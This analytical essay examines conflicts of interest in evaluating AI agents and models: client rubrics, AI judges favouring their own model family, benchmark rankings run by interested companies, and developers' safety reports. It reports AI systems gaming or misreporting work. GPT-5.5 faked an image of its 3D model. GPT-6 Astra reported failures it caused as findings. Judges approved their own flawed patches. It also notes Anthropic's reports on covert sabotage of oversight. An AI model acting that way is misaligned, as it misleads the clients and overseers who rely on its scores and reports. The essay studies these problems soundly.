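Lei lists a weight and a threshold in each verifier's definition but does not say who sets them. Some limits do come from clients. On Mercor's sample dashboard for an invoice agent, one verifier checks that the agent held back any invoice outside a 2% tolerance "the client defined". But a client that wrote every criterion and left the weights to Mercor could still get version B.

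Salesforce's clients decide which results count as a pass and what share of conversations to score. Each scorer reports its own result, so there are no weights. Clients can make mistakes in these settings, and Salesforce's own worked example seems to contain one. Its scorer returns 1 if a customer gave up before the agent solved the problem, and one setting marks that result as a failure. But another setting puts the threshold at 1, and Salesforce defines a score at or above the threshold as a pass, so the same result would also pass.

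A seller who can change a rubric could raise a score by dropping a hard criterion. Lei describes a fixer that edits the agent but not its verifiers, which is a useful separation. But Gonzalez and colleagues also want the tests to grow as new failures appear, so a 90% score in March may not mean the same thing as a 90% score in September. Running both versions of the agent on both versions of the tests would show how much of a change in score came from the agent. Salesforce's clients can add versions of a scorer but can't delete old ones, which leaves a record. But they can switch a scorer off or score fewer conversations without creating a new version.

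In *Your agent is only as good as your evals*, Mercor promises clients of its separate evaluation service a reusable set of tests that they own. Mercor still knows what is in those tests because it built them. If it also tunes the agent, the client needs other test cases that Mercor has never seen.

### When the client cannot write a good rubric

The main objection to client-defined rubrics is that many clients lack the expertise or time to write them well. Gonzalez and colleagues say that employees need to understand how to write evaluations and be ready to spend significant time on them. They have an interest in saying so, since Mercor sells the alternative, but others agree. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026), a guide to testing coding agents, observes that people write vague criteria because they assume the grader knows what they know. For example, two reviewers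 can disagree about whether code has "proper error handling".

Tuning makes any error in the grading standard more harmful. In one of Wahi's projects, a software bug labelled a contract compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, so the judge marked its answer wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

One reply is that a client can control a rubric without drafting it. Mercor could write the criteria, and the client could approve them, set the weights and veto later changes. A manager could help set the weights without thinking in numbers, by reading ten pairs of briefs, one each from versions A and B of the agent, and choosing the better one in each pair. If the manager keeps preferring version A's briefs while the weighted score favours version B, the weights are wrong.

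Better formats also help. Microsoft recommends short checklists of what passes, what fails and when a check doesn't apply. Someone then marks five to ten real outputs by hand and compares the verdicts with the AI judge's. A disagreement usually means the wording is ambiguous. This would take an afternoon rather than weeks, but it may not be enough. Wahi reworded a rubric for judging code over four rounds without improving the judge's agreement with the reference scores. Requiring the judge to write an explanation before giving a score then raised exact agreement from 43% to 52%.

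A client can also hire someone else to write the rubric, preferably a company that isn't tuning the agent. Mercor can do this when it doesn't build the agent. Its experts produced 160 test tasks for the finance company Ramp in six weeks. But Mercor also sells improvements to agents that other companies have built. It then benefits from a low score beforehand, which helps it win the work, and a high score afterward, which shows that the work succeeded, so the client should check both.

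## AI graders that favour their own model family

An agent's score can be too high if the AI judge runs on the same model, even when the client writes the rubric and uses a held-out test. This can happen unintentionally. A seller that already pays for one company's model has practical reasons to use it for both jobs, and programmers often ask a coding agent to review its own work before they accept it.

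An AI judge receives a prompt containing the task, the agent's answer and usually a rubric, and replies with a score. If the prompt contains two answers, the judge replies with the label of the one it prefers. Because a language model gives every possible next word a probability, researchers can also measure how strong that preference is. A judge that gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3 moderately prefers A. The order of the answers can affect the choice. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that swapping two answers reversed the choice of OpenAI's GPT-4 25% of the time and that of Meta's Llama 2 89% of the time. Careful researchers therefore run each comparison twice, once in each order.

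### Why a model may go easy on its own work

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to score its own model's output higher than the quality warrants. One likely cause is familiarity. A model writes by choosing words it finds probable, so its own answers look predictable when it judges them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues that traced self-preference to this effect, with judges giving higher scores to more predictable text. A judge may also favour an answer because it recognises its own model's style.

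An agent and a judge built on the same model also tend to miss the same things. The research group Epoch AI gives AI models tasks from its own work and grades their work by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge running on GPT-6 Astra might well accept that finding, since it would be prone to the same mistake. Khullar and colleagues also cite a study by Tsui and colleagues in which models corrected errors in other people's text but left identical errors in their own.

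### Measuring the bias

A judge that often picks its own model's answers may simply be right, so a measure of self-preference needs a comparison:

self-preference = rate at which the judge prefers its own outputs − rate at which disinterested graders prefer the same outputs

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer from its own model and one from a rival. The judge picks its own model's answer in 60 pairs, while disinterested graders pick that model's answer in 50 of them. Self-preference is 60% − 50%, or 10 percentage points. If the disinterested graders had also picked it 60 times, self-preference would be zero, because the judge's model would have written the better answer more often.

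A grader can be right to prefer AI work to that of experts. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI-written reviews of research papers with reviews by well-paid specialists, and found the AI's reviews better on every measure they could construct. Part of the evidence came from an AI judge made by a different company from the reviewer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favoured reviews written by Anthropic's Claude in 132 decided comparisons, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reported that former journal editors, judging blind, also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The editors' verdict is more reassuring, since GPT-5.5 and Claude could both be biased towards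 AI prose.

On other work, the same preference could be a mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks and found that none met the standard for employees, so a judge that preferred their output to an employee's acceptable work would probably be wrong. Epoch's staff know what the work is for, although they have some personal stake when they grade models that might replace them.

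*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how models ranked their own answers with how other models ranked those same answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen series, answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which appeared in random order without names. All eight judges placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Moving up one place means beating one more of seven rivals, so 1.22 places is a self-preference of about 17 percentage points.

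The same conversion works for individual judges. The table gives five of them, with rounded figures.

| Judge | Share of rivals its answers beat, by its own ranking | By the other judges' rankings | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 48% | 42 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 62% | 32 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 86% | 14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 50% | 9 points |
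| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19% | 14% | 5 points |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges mostly agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above 90% of rival answers, while the other judges ranked them about average. Qwen 3.8 27B wrote the weakest answers of the eight models and still ranked them slightly too high.

These figures may understate the bias, because the seven outside judges always included one from the same maker, which may have shared it. All eight judges may also share preferences that the comparison cannot detect. For example, they liked long answers, and an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. Ansari and colleagues have not finished checking the judges against doctors' opinions, so some judges may have been right about their own answers and the others wrong.

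A seller could also hide the bias by reporting scores instead of rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did, so its scores alone would not suggest favouritism. But it still ranked its answers above 94% of the competition, apparently because it marked all answers harshly and its own a little less harshly.

### Recognition, familiarity and family ties

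Panickssery and colleagues thought models might favour their own writing because they recognise it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, pick the better of two summaries and, separately, identify which summary was their own. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. All the models tended to favour their own summaries. They had no human ratings of the summaries, but for each pair of models, the rates at which the two judges preferred their own work added up to more than 100%, so the two could not both have been right.

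Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose with it. This suggests that recognition contributes to the bias, though the researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it.

Later experiments suggest that familiarity is a more likely cause. Ansari and colleagues told judges which model had written each answer to 200 questions, and self-preference fell by about 8%. It should have risen if judges favoured answers because they knew who had written them. Hiding the names is therefore a weak safeguard, since most of the bias remains without them.

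Judges can also favour models trained on their output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge these "students" against one another. They measured bias by comparing a judge's win rate for its own student with the average of two judges' rates for that student. When GPT-4o was paired with Gemini, the judge's rate for its own student was 23.6% above the average. If a student's average win rate were 50%, its own teacher would give it about 62% and the other judge about 38%. The pairing of GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 showed almost no such effect, so the bias is common but not universal.

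The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant. It was 8.9% when the judge was a close relative of the teacher (for example, GPT-4 Turbo judging a student of GPT-4o) and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series by the same maker. Judges that assess text about images may also favour their own family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), the judge favoured its relative in nine of the 12 pairings of different Qwen models.

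The judges in Li and colleagues' experiment did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their students' answers. But a small program trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the teachers' habits had left traces in the answers. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so a judge can evidently favour a style without identifying its source.

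This makes it harder for a buyer to check that a judge is independent. The agent's model may have learned partly from the outputs of another company's model, and developers rarely disclose their training data.

### Stronger models are not reliably fairer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether more capable models make fairer judges. They had 20 models answer 100 general questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models. A model's choice of its own answer counted only if it chose that answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second.

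Some judges pick a winner more readily than others, so Yang and colleagues also measured a baseline. They showed each judge pairs of equal answers by other models, again in both orders, and recorded how often it chose the answer they had designated in advance. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons and the designated one in 43.4% of baseline comparisons, a bias of 30.7 percentage points towards itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% and the designated one in 42.2%, a bias of 22.9 points against itself.

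Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its skill at judging predicted its bias. Of the thirteen models that could reliably tell a good answer from a much worse one, six favoured themselves by more than eight points, four were biased against themselves by at least that much, and only three were roughly neutral.

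Yang and colleagues' finding that nine models were self-critical is hard to reconcile with Ansari and colleagues' result, in which all eight models favoured themselves. Yang and colleagues tested older models on general questions, and their results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini correctly identifying which answers were equal. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, people agreed with the two models on 79.8% of pairs. If GPT-5 and Gemini undervalued a certain style, a model that wrote in that style and rated it correctly would appear to favour itself. Neither study gives a buyer reason to assume that the best model is the fairest judge. In Ansari and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 wrote the best medical answers but had a larger bias than either Qwen model, whose answers were the worst.

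### Marking in the same conversation

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models for a related problem they call self-attribution bias, in which a model may rate the same work differently depending on whether the conversation presents it as the model's own. In the part of the study that used code, a model wrote a patch, or proposed software fix, and rated how likely it was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed whether the patch worked.

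When GPT-5 rated its patches in a new conversation, a working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a failing one. The chance fell to 92% when it rated them later in the conversation in which it had written them, and to 89% when it wrote and rated a patch in a single reply. The ratings of failing patches rose most, which is where leniency does the most harm. Another test used patches with security flaws that hidden instructions had induced the model to write. In one version of that test, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier work.

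The bias came from placing the patch where the model's own replies appear. Just telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, usually less than half a point out of 10. More reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce the bias.

The bias is easy to miss in testing. When GPT-5's patches were presented in the same formats, as if Claude Sonnet 4 had written them, Claude separated good from bad as well as ever. A seller that tests its judge on stock examples from elsewhere would therefore overestimate how well the judge rates its own work. The remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation before asking for a rating, which costs a little more because the model has to process the material again. This doesn't remove the preference for a familiar style, though, since Ansari and colleagues' judges showed it when ranking unlabelled answers they had not just written.

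### What the remedies cost and what they miss

Rewording the judge's instructions is easy but mostly does little to reduce self-preference. Li and colleagues tested several fixes on pairs of answers that people had already compared. They measured bias as the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly favoured answers from a model trained on its outputs, minus the rate at which it wrongly rejected them. This gap was 17.8 points with the original prompt, 18.3 with a changed prompt and 15.6 when the judge reasoned step by step. Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric, and self-preference barely changed.

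Yang and colleagues had more success by having judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then counting the votes. This reduced the bias in four strongly biased models by an average of only 31.5%, with a 70% drop in LongCat and much smaller improvements in the other three. The method also needs more computing.

Using a judge model from another company removes the most direct tie between the judge and the agent it grades. This costs little beyond the fee for a second model, although the client must agree to let another company process its data. If two agents are competing, the judge should be unrelated to both. For example, replacing a GPT judge with a Google model could shift the advantage from an agent built on GPT to one built on Gemini. The client should also choose the judge, or at least approve it before seeing any results, because a seller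 that tries five outside judges and keeps the one that scores its agent highest has not made the grading more independent.

Using a judge from a different company does not fix weaknesses that judges share, such as a preference for long answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several kinds of bias. Switching companies also does not help if the agent's model was trained on the new judge's output.

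Ansari and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several model families, but they did not test one. Suppose a panel has one judge from each of four makers, and only GPT-5.6 Sol is biased towards Sol's answers. Averaging the four judges' scores would reduce Sol's 42-point self-preference to about 10 points. Leaving Sol off the panel would reduce it to zero and save money. A panel is more useful for showing where judges disagree, although it can't correct a mistake they all make. Readers can see those disagreements only if the seller publishes each judge's results and not just the average.

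Larger panels cost more, but small ones are cheap. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 answers, or about four cents per answer.

**Fixed checks** have no self-preference because they are ordinary code, with no style of their own to favour. They are cheap to run, but someone has to write them for each kind of task. They also cover the least in subjects where the bias is worst. Li and colleagues found the smallest leakage in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and more in subjective work such as writing. Programming was also among the more affected subjects, but a client can at least run the code.

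When an AI judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions, the result can still depend on the judge. Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even when the criteria were fully objective.

**Calibration** means having people grade a sample and using their grades to correct the judge. It did best in Li and colleagues' comparison, where an adjustment based on a held-out set reduced the gap from 17.8 points to 7.3. But another form, which they call auto-calibration, raised the gap to 20.7.

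In the simplest version, a client has people mark 200 of an agent's answers, chosen at random. Suppose the judge passed 60% of them and the people pass 50%. The client then subtracts 10 percentage points from the judge's overall pass rate. If the judge had wrongly passed 30 answers and wrongly failed 10, the 95% margin of error on that correction would be about six points either way. Yang and colleagues assume that three people mark each answer, at two to three minutes apiece and $25 an hour. At those rates, the sample would cost between $500 and $750. Doctors or lawyers would charge far more and take longer.

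Calibration corrects the total but not the individual verdicts. For a check like the one Zendesk runs before billing, it could bring a month's bill close to the right amount without identifying the customers who still had a problem. It also depends on human markers, who can disagree, so the client should have more than one person mark each answer without telling them what the judge decided.

The correction also goes out of date. Yang and colleagues advise checking judges periodically, because a new version of a model may behave differently. If the seller keeps tuning the agent to the judge, as in Mercor's loop, the agent can drift from the human standard even when the judge stays the same. The client then needs a new sample of the updated agent's work after each major update.

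## Benchmark rankings published by companies with a stake in them

Few clients have time to test every agent they might buy, so most start with published scores. These usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that different models attempt. Developers publish scores when they launch a model, and other companies publish rankings that cover many developers. The publisher often sells one of the ranked models, or sells services to companies that do.

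### Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a table comparing it with two other Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The table includes the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark of freelance projects such as floor plans, adverts and 3D models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports RLI scores of 41.3% for the new model, 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for the older Fable 5.1, but none for Gemini.

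The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built the RLI with Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's 240 projects come from professionals on the freelance site Upwork, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. Three reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six percentage points, so luck in the sample can't explain a lead of 20 points over GPT-6 Astra. Choices by whoever ran the test could affect the results more than sampling luck does.

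One choice in running a benchmark is the effort setting, which controls how much computing a model uses for reasoning. Anthropic ran most models at their highest setting, but ran Fable 5.2 on the RLI at High, a lower setting. This may not have been a handicap, since more effort doesn't always help. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Fable at Max effort cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the cheaper Xhigh setting. Anthropic's table shows the Xhigh score. A developer knows which setting suits its own model and has little reason to search as hard for the best setting for a rival's.

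The publisher also chooses the agent's tools, its budget and how many times it can revise its work. Even a tester with no stake in the results has to make these decisions, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows. Its agents had more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. Most models had $50 per project, but Fable 5 costs more to run, so it had $150 to let it finish. Fable 5 scored 15.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The larger budget was reasonable, but a client with $50 to spend per project would want to know about it.

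Grading could make a bigger difference than any of these settings. Anthropic does not name the RLI graders in its table and refers readers to a separate technical document for its methods. The Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge that it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while people gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its crude 3D model. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file, which today's agents do unreliably.

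Anthropic's score of 17.9% for Fable 5.1 is reassuringly close to the 15.8% that human graders had given Fable 5. A judge that doubled or tripled scores would probably have put Fable 5.1 well above 15.8%.

A publisher also decides which tests and rivals to include. Franzen counted 15 lines of scores in the table, and one of Anthropic's two new models led on 13. But on three of those 13, Anthropic lists no score from any other company. Gemini 4 Carbon is missing from seven lines, perhaps partly because Google had released it only to selected users. On the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, each company's score comes from different tasks. Still, Anthropic did include a business automation test on which Gemini 4 Carbon beat its own Fable, 53.9% to 51.4%.

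### Looking for independent scores

A score from the RLI's makers could serve as a check on the 41.3%, but the July 2026 Scale Labs ranking, which has Fable 5 in first place, predates Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page takes its results from the makers' rankings, so it does not provide a second measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the RLI gain alone shows Fable can do work that was previously impossible for AI. That conclusion relies heavily on a single result reported by the company selling the model.

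Other tests support the claim that Fable 5.2 is a strong model, but not the size of its lead on freelance work. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. O'Shei adds that Fable averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, which the score alone does not show.

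An earlier version of the index had Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra beats Fable 5.1 on seven of the 11 rows where both have a score. The index and the table use different tests, so the difference isn't evidence of unfair treatment. But a company launching an upgrade has less reason to find the best set-up for the model it is replacing, and a weak score for the old model makes the new one look better.

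Independent rankings also depend on their publishers' choices. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 17 days after Anthropic published its table. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate, so a client in real estate would learn little from their ranking.

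Outsiders sometimes can't test the same product the company tested. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* says the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 blocked some test questions. Evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to the older Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis sent about 8% of tasks to Opus 4.8, so part of the score it gave Fable 5 came from another model. Several of the best scores in the November table belong to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, without Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Only approved organisations can use Mythos 5.2, which limits who can check those scores.

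### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023, avoids some of these problems by letting the public do the grading. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that takes account of the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, if two models have ratings A and B, the chance that the first wins is

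1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A 17-point lead therefore means winning about 52% of the time, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%. Small differences in quality can determine first place.

Developers don't score their own models on Chatbot Arena, but some could choose which scores the public saw. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let certain companies test several versions of a model under false names and publish only the one they preferred. They identified 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google on the main site between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the ranking for models that handle images. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a competing developer, and they disclose that their own experience with the site prompted the study.

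Researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck could affect the ratings. One copy received 1052 and the other 1069, with four models or versions from other companies between them. Each rating's margin of error was about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

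Publishing only the best of several ratings rewards luck, as does keeping the best version of an agent in Mercor's tuning loop. A 20-point margin of error implies that ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If all versions are equally good and their ratings vary by that much, the highest rating will be too high, on average, by the following amounts.

| Versions tested | Expected inflation of the best rating |
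|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

The inflation is proportional to the standard deviation, so quadrupling the number of votes would halve it. It grows slowly with the number of versions, so a limit of five would still allow more than half the inflation possible with 27.

Real versions differ in quality, so some of the gain from picking the best one is genuine. If quality and luck each had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten versions would rate about 22 points above average, and half of that would be real. Singh and colleagues' simulations also mix quality and luck. Their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence that luck matters, though two copies can't show how much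 Meta gained from 27 versions.

Private tests also supply training material, because a developer can record the questions that users put to its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, up from 23.5% with no Arena data, but it improved little on other tasks. So a developer can climb the ranking by training its model on the questions Arena's users ask and the answers they prefer, as Mercor's agents can learn what a verifier rewards.

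### Llama 4 and the operators' reply

The private tests attracted attention because of Meta's Llama 4 launch in April 2025. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on Chatbot Arena. But the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the downloadable model. Meta mentioned this in its launch material, though not prominently. When Chatbot Arena's operators added the public version, it ranked 32nd. They said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they promised to revise their own policies.

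The experimental version's rating may have been accurate, since a model tuned for conversation may be more pleasant to talk to. But readers took it as a rating of the released version. A rule that only the released version may carry the model's name would have prevented this confusion, regardless of which version Meta preferred.

Later that month, the operators rejected much of Singh and colleagues' criticism. They said they had written publicly about pre-release testing since March 2024, and that any developer could submit models. They also argued that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody else could use. They were more receptive to changing how the site chooses which models to show.

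Developers have good reasons to test unfinished models privately, and the site could allow this without inflating their scores. Once a developer has chosen a version, the operators could discard its earlier votes and rate it only on new ones. That would remove the inflation without revealing anything about the rejected versions. Adding new votes to the old ones also helps, but slowly. If a model gets 3,000 votes before release and 27,000 afterwards, an initial excess of 15 points shrinks to 1.5, but only after the developer has had launch-day publicity for the higher score.

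Singh and colleagues wanted the site to go further and publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. They also suggested limiting how many private versions a developer could have at a time, for example to three. Publishing every score would let readers see how many versions a developer had tried before getting a rating, though developers might respond by choosing their best version elsewhere. Neither proposal would stop developers from tuning models to voters' taste.

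Public voting has another weakness. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a voter can ask a model to identify itself before judging its answers. Someone who wanted a particular company to win could then vote for its model every time.

The operators have since gained a commercial interest of their own, having formed a company in 2025 and begun selling evaluation services to AI developers. Design Arena, a similar site for design work, has the same problem, according to Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest*, because its main paying customers are the developers it ranks. The site pairs models at random, hides their names, and marks ratings based on few votes as preliminary. These measures make it harder to favour a customer in individual votes, but Design Arena still decides how to run the ranking.

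### Companies that train the models they rank

Scale AI recruits people to write examples of good answers, which it sells to developers as training data. It also ranks models using secret test questions, which are harder to train on than those in public benchmarks. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* notes that Scale's customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it also ranks. A company that both sells training data and designs tests has an incentive to choose tasks on which its customers do well, since their high rankings also advertise its data.

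The bias could arise even if the company tries to be fair. People who write training answers may favour a model that has picked up their style, just as AI judges can favour models trained on their output.

The article tests this idea with a simulation in which two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, play the parts of two data companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and each set of answers was used to train a separate model. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two trained models on about 800 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that model only 39.1% of the time. When these results were converted into ratings, GPT-4o's choices put the model trained on its own answers 7 points ahead, and Claude's choices put the model trained on its own answers 81 points ahead.

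The choice of grader therefore changed the winner. It is less clear who was biased, because no disinterested grader judged which student was better. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude's student may have been stronger. The article calls this the mildest form of the bias, since neither company leaks its test questions. But the simulation is extreme in another respect, because one AI model wrote all of a student's training answers and then did all of a company's grading. A real company employs many people with different tastes, and it can keep those who write training answers away from the tests.

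The article also proposes that such companies publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and put barriers between departments, as financial firms do. Readers could then see which ranked developers are customers, and having separate staff for training and testing would keep the same people's tastes from shaping both. Neither measure would remove the company's interest in keeping large customers happy.

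Scale's position became more awkward in June 2025, when Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake and hired Scale's chief executive. Scale now had a large shareholder that also develops models, an ownership problem that credit rating agencies share. The stake carried no voting rights and is not evidence that Scale has graded Meta's models generously. But Scale also runs the human grading for the RLI. Human graders avoid the errors of the AI judge described above, but a developer that competes with Meta could reasonably question their independence because they work for a company Meta partly owns.

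The RLI has some protection against favouritism. Its reviewers compare each piece of work with a professional's under published rules, and a majority of three decides the final verdict. The Scale Labs page reports 94.4% agreement between reviewers, but agents failed nearly every project when the benchmark began, so chance alone could produce a similar figure. Two reviewers who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time.

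Mercor has a similar conflict of interest to Scale's. It recruits experts to train developers' models, and it also publishes the AI Productivity Index, a benchmark that ranks models on work in fields such as law, medicine and investment banking. The people qualified to write a hard law test are mostly the same people a developer would hire to teach a model law. Mercor is therefore well placed to build the test, but some models have probably already learned from people with the same training and habits as the graders. Mercor could check for this by having lawyers who have never worked for it grade some of the answers.

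### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the benchmark itself. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI publicly disclosed the funding only after that announcement, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it.

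In January 2025, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors. Company funding is useful because mathematicians need to be paid to write a hard test. But a rival developer had no such access, and even a company that never trains on the problems can use them to decide which version of a model to keep.

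The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI used a newer set of problems, OpenAI may have given its model more computing time in its own test, and the version OpenAI released was different from the one it had tested in December. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

The 50 withheld solutions allow a more direct check. If a model had learned the answers, it should do better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI holds than on the other 50, provided the two sets are equally hard. But for a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 percentage points. The check could therefore expose wholesale memorisation but would probably miss a smaller advantage.

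## AI developers' safety reports and the evaluators they pay

The developers that publish benchmark scores also judge whether their own models are safe to use and sell, and finding a model unsafe can cost them a lot of money. If a new model would bring in $400 million a month, delaying its release by six weeks because of a safety finding postpones about $550 million in sales, and some customers will sign with a competitor in the meantime.

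Developers also face less threat of exposure than sellers of customer-service agents, whose clients can check whether customers still have a problem. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 and a disinterested expert puts it at one in 500, there will probably be no catastrophe in either case, so experience will rarely show who was right. If a catastrophe does happen, most of the harm falls on people who never bought anything from the developer. Developers still have real reasons to be careful, because a catastrophe would also harm their own staff and even a minor incident can lead to lawsuits and new rules. But those reasons may not be enough when the evidence is doubtful and a launch date is close.

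### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

Since 2025, Anthropic has published its own assessments of the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend (misalignment). The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the models the company had in mid-July, raised the rating from very low to low.

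Anthropic supports that rating with eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight unnoticed. Anthropic then argues that the faults it knows about are unlikely to do great harm, that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden faults that affect their behaviour generally, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the harm that misalignment could cause. It also claims to have considered the right dangers.

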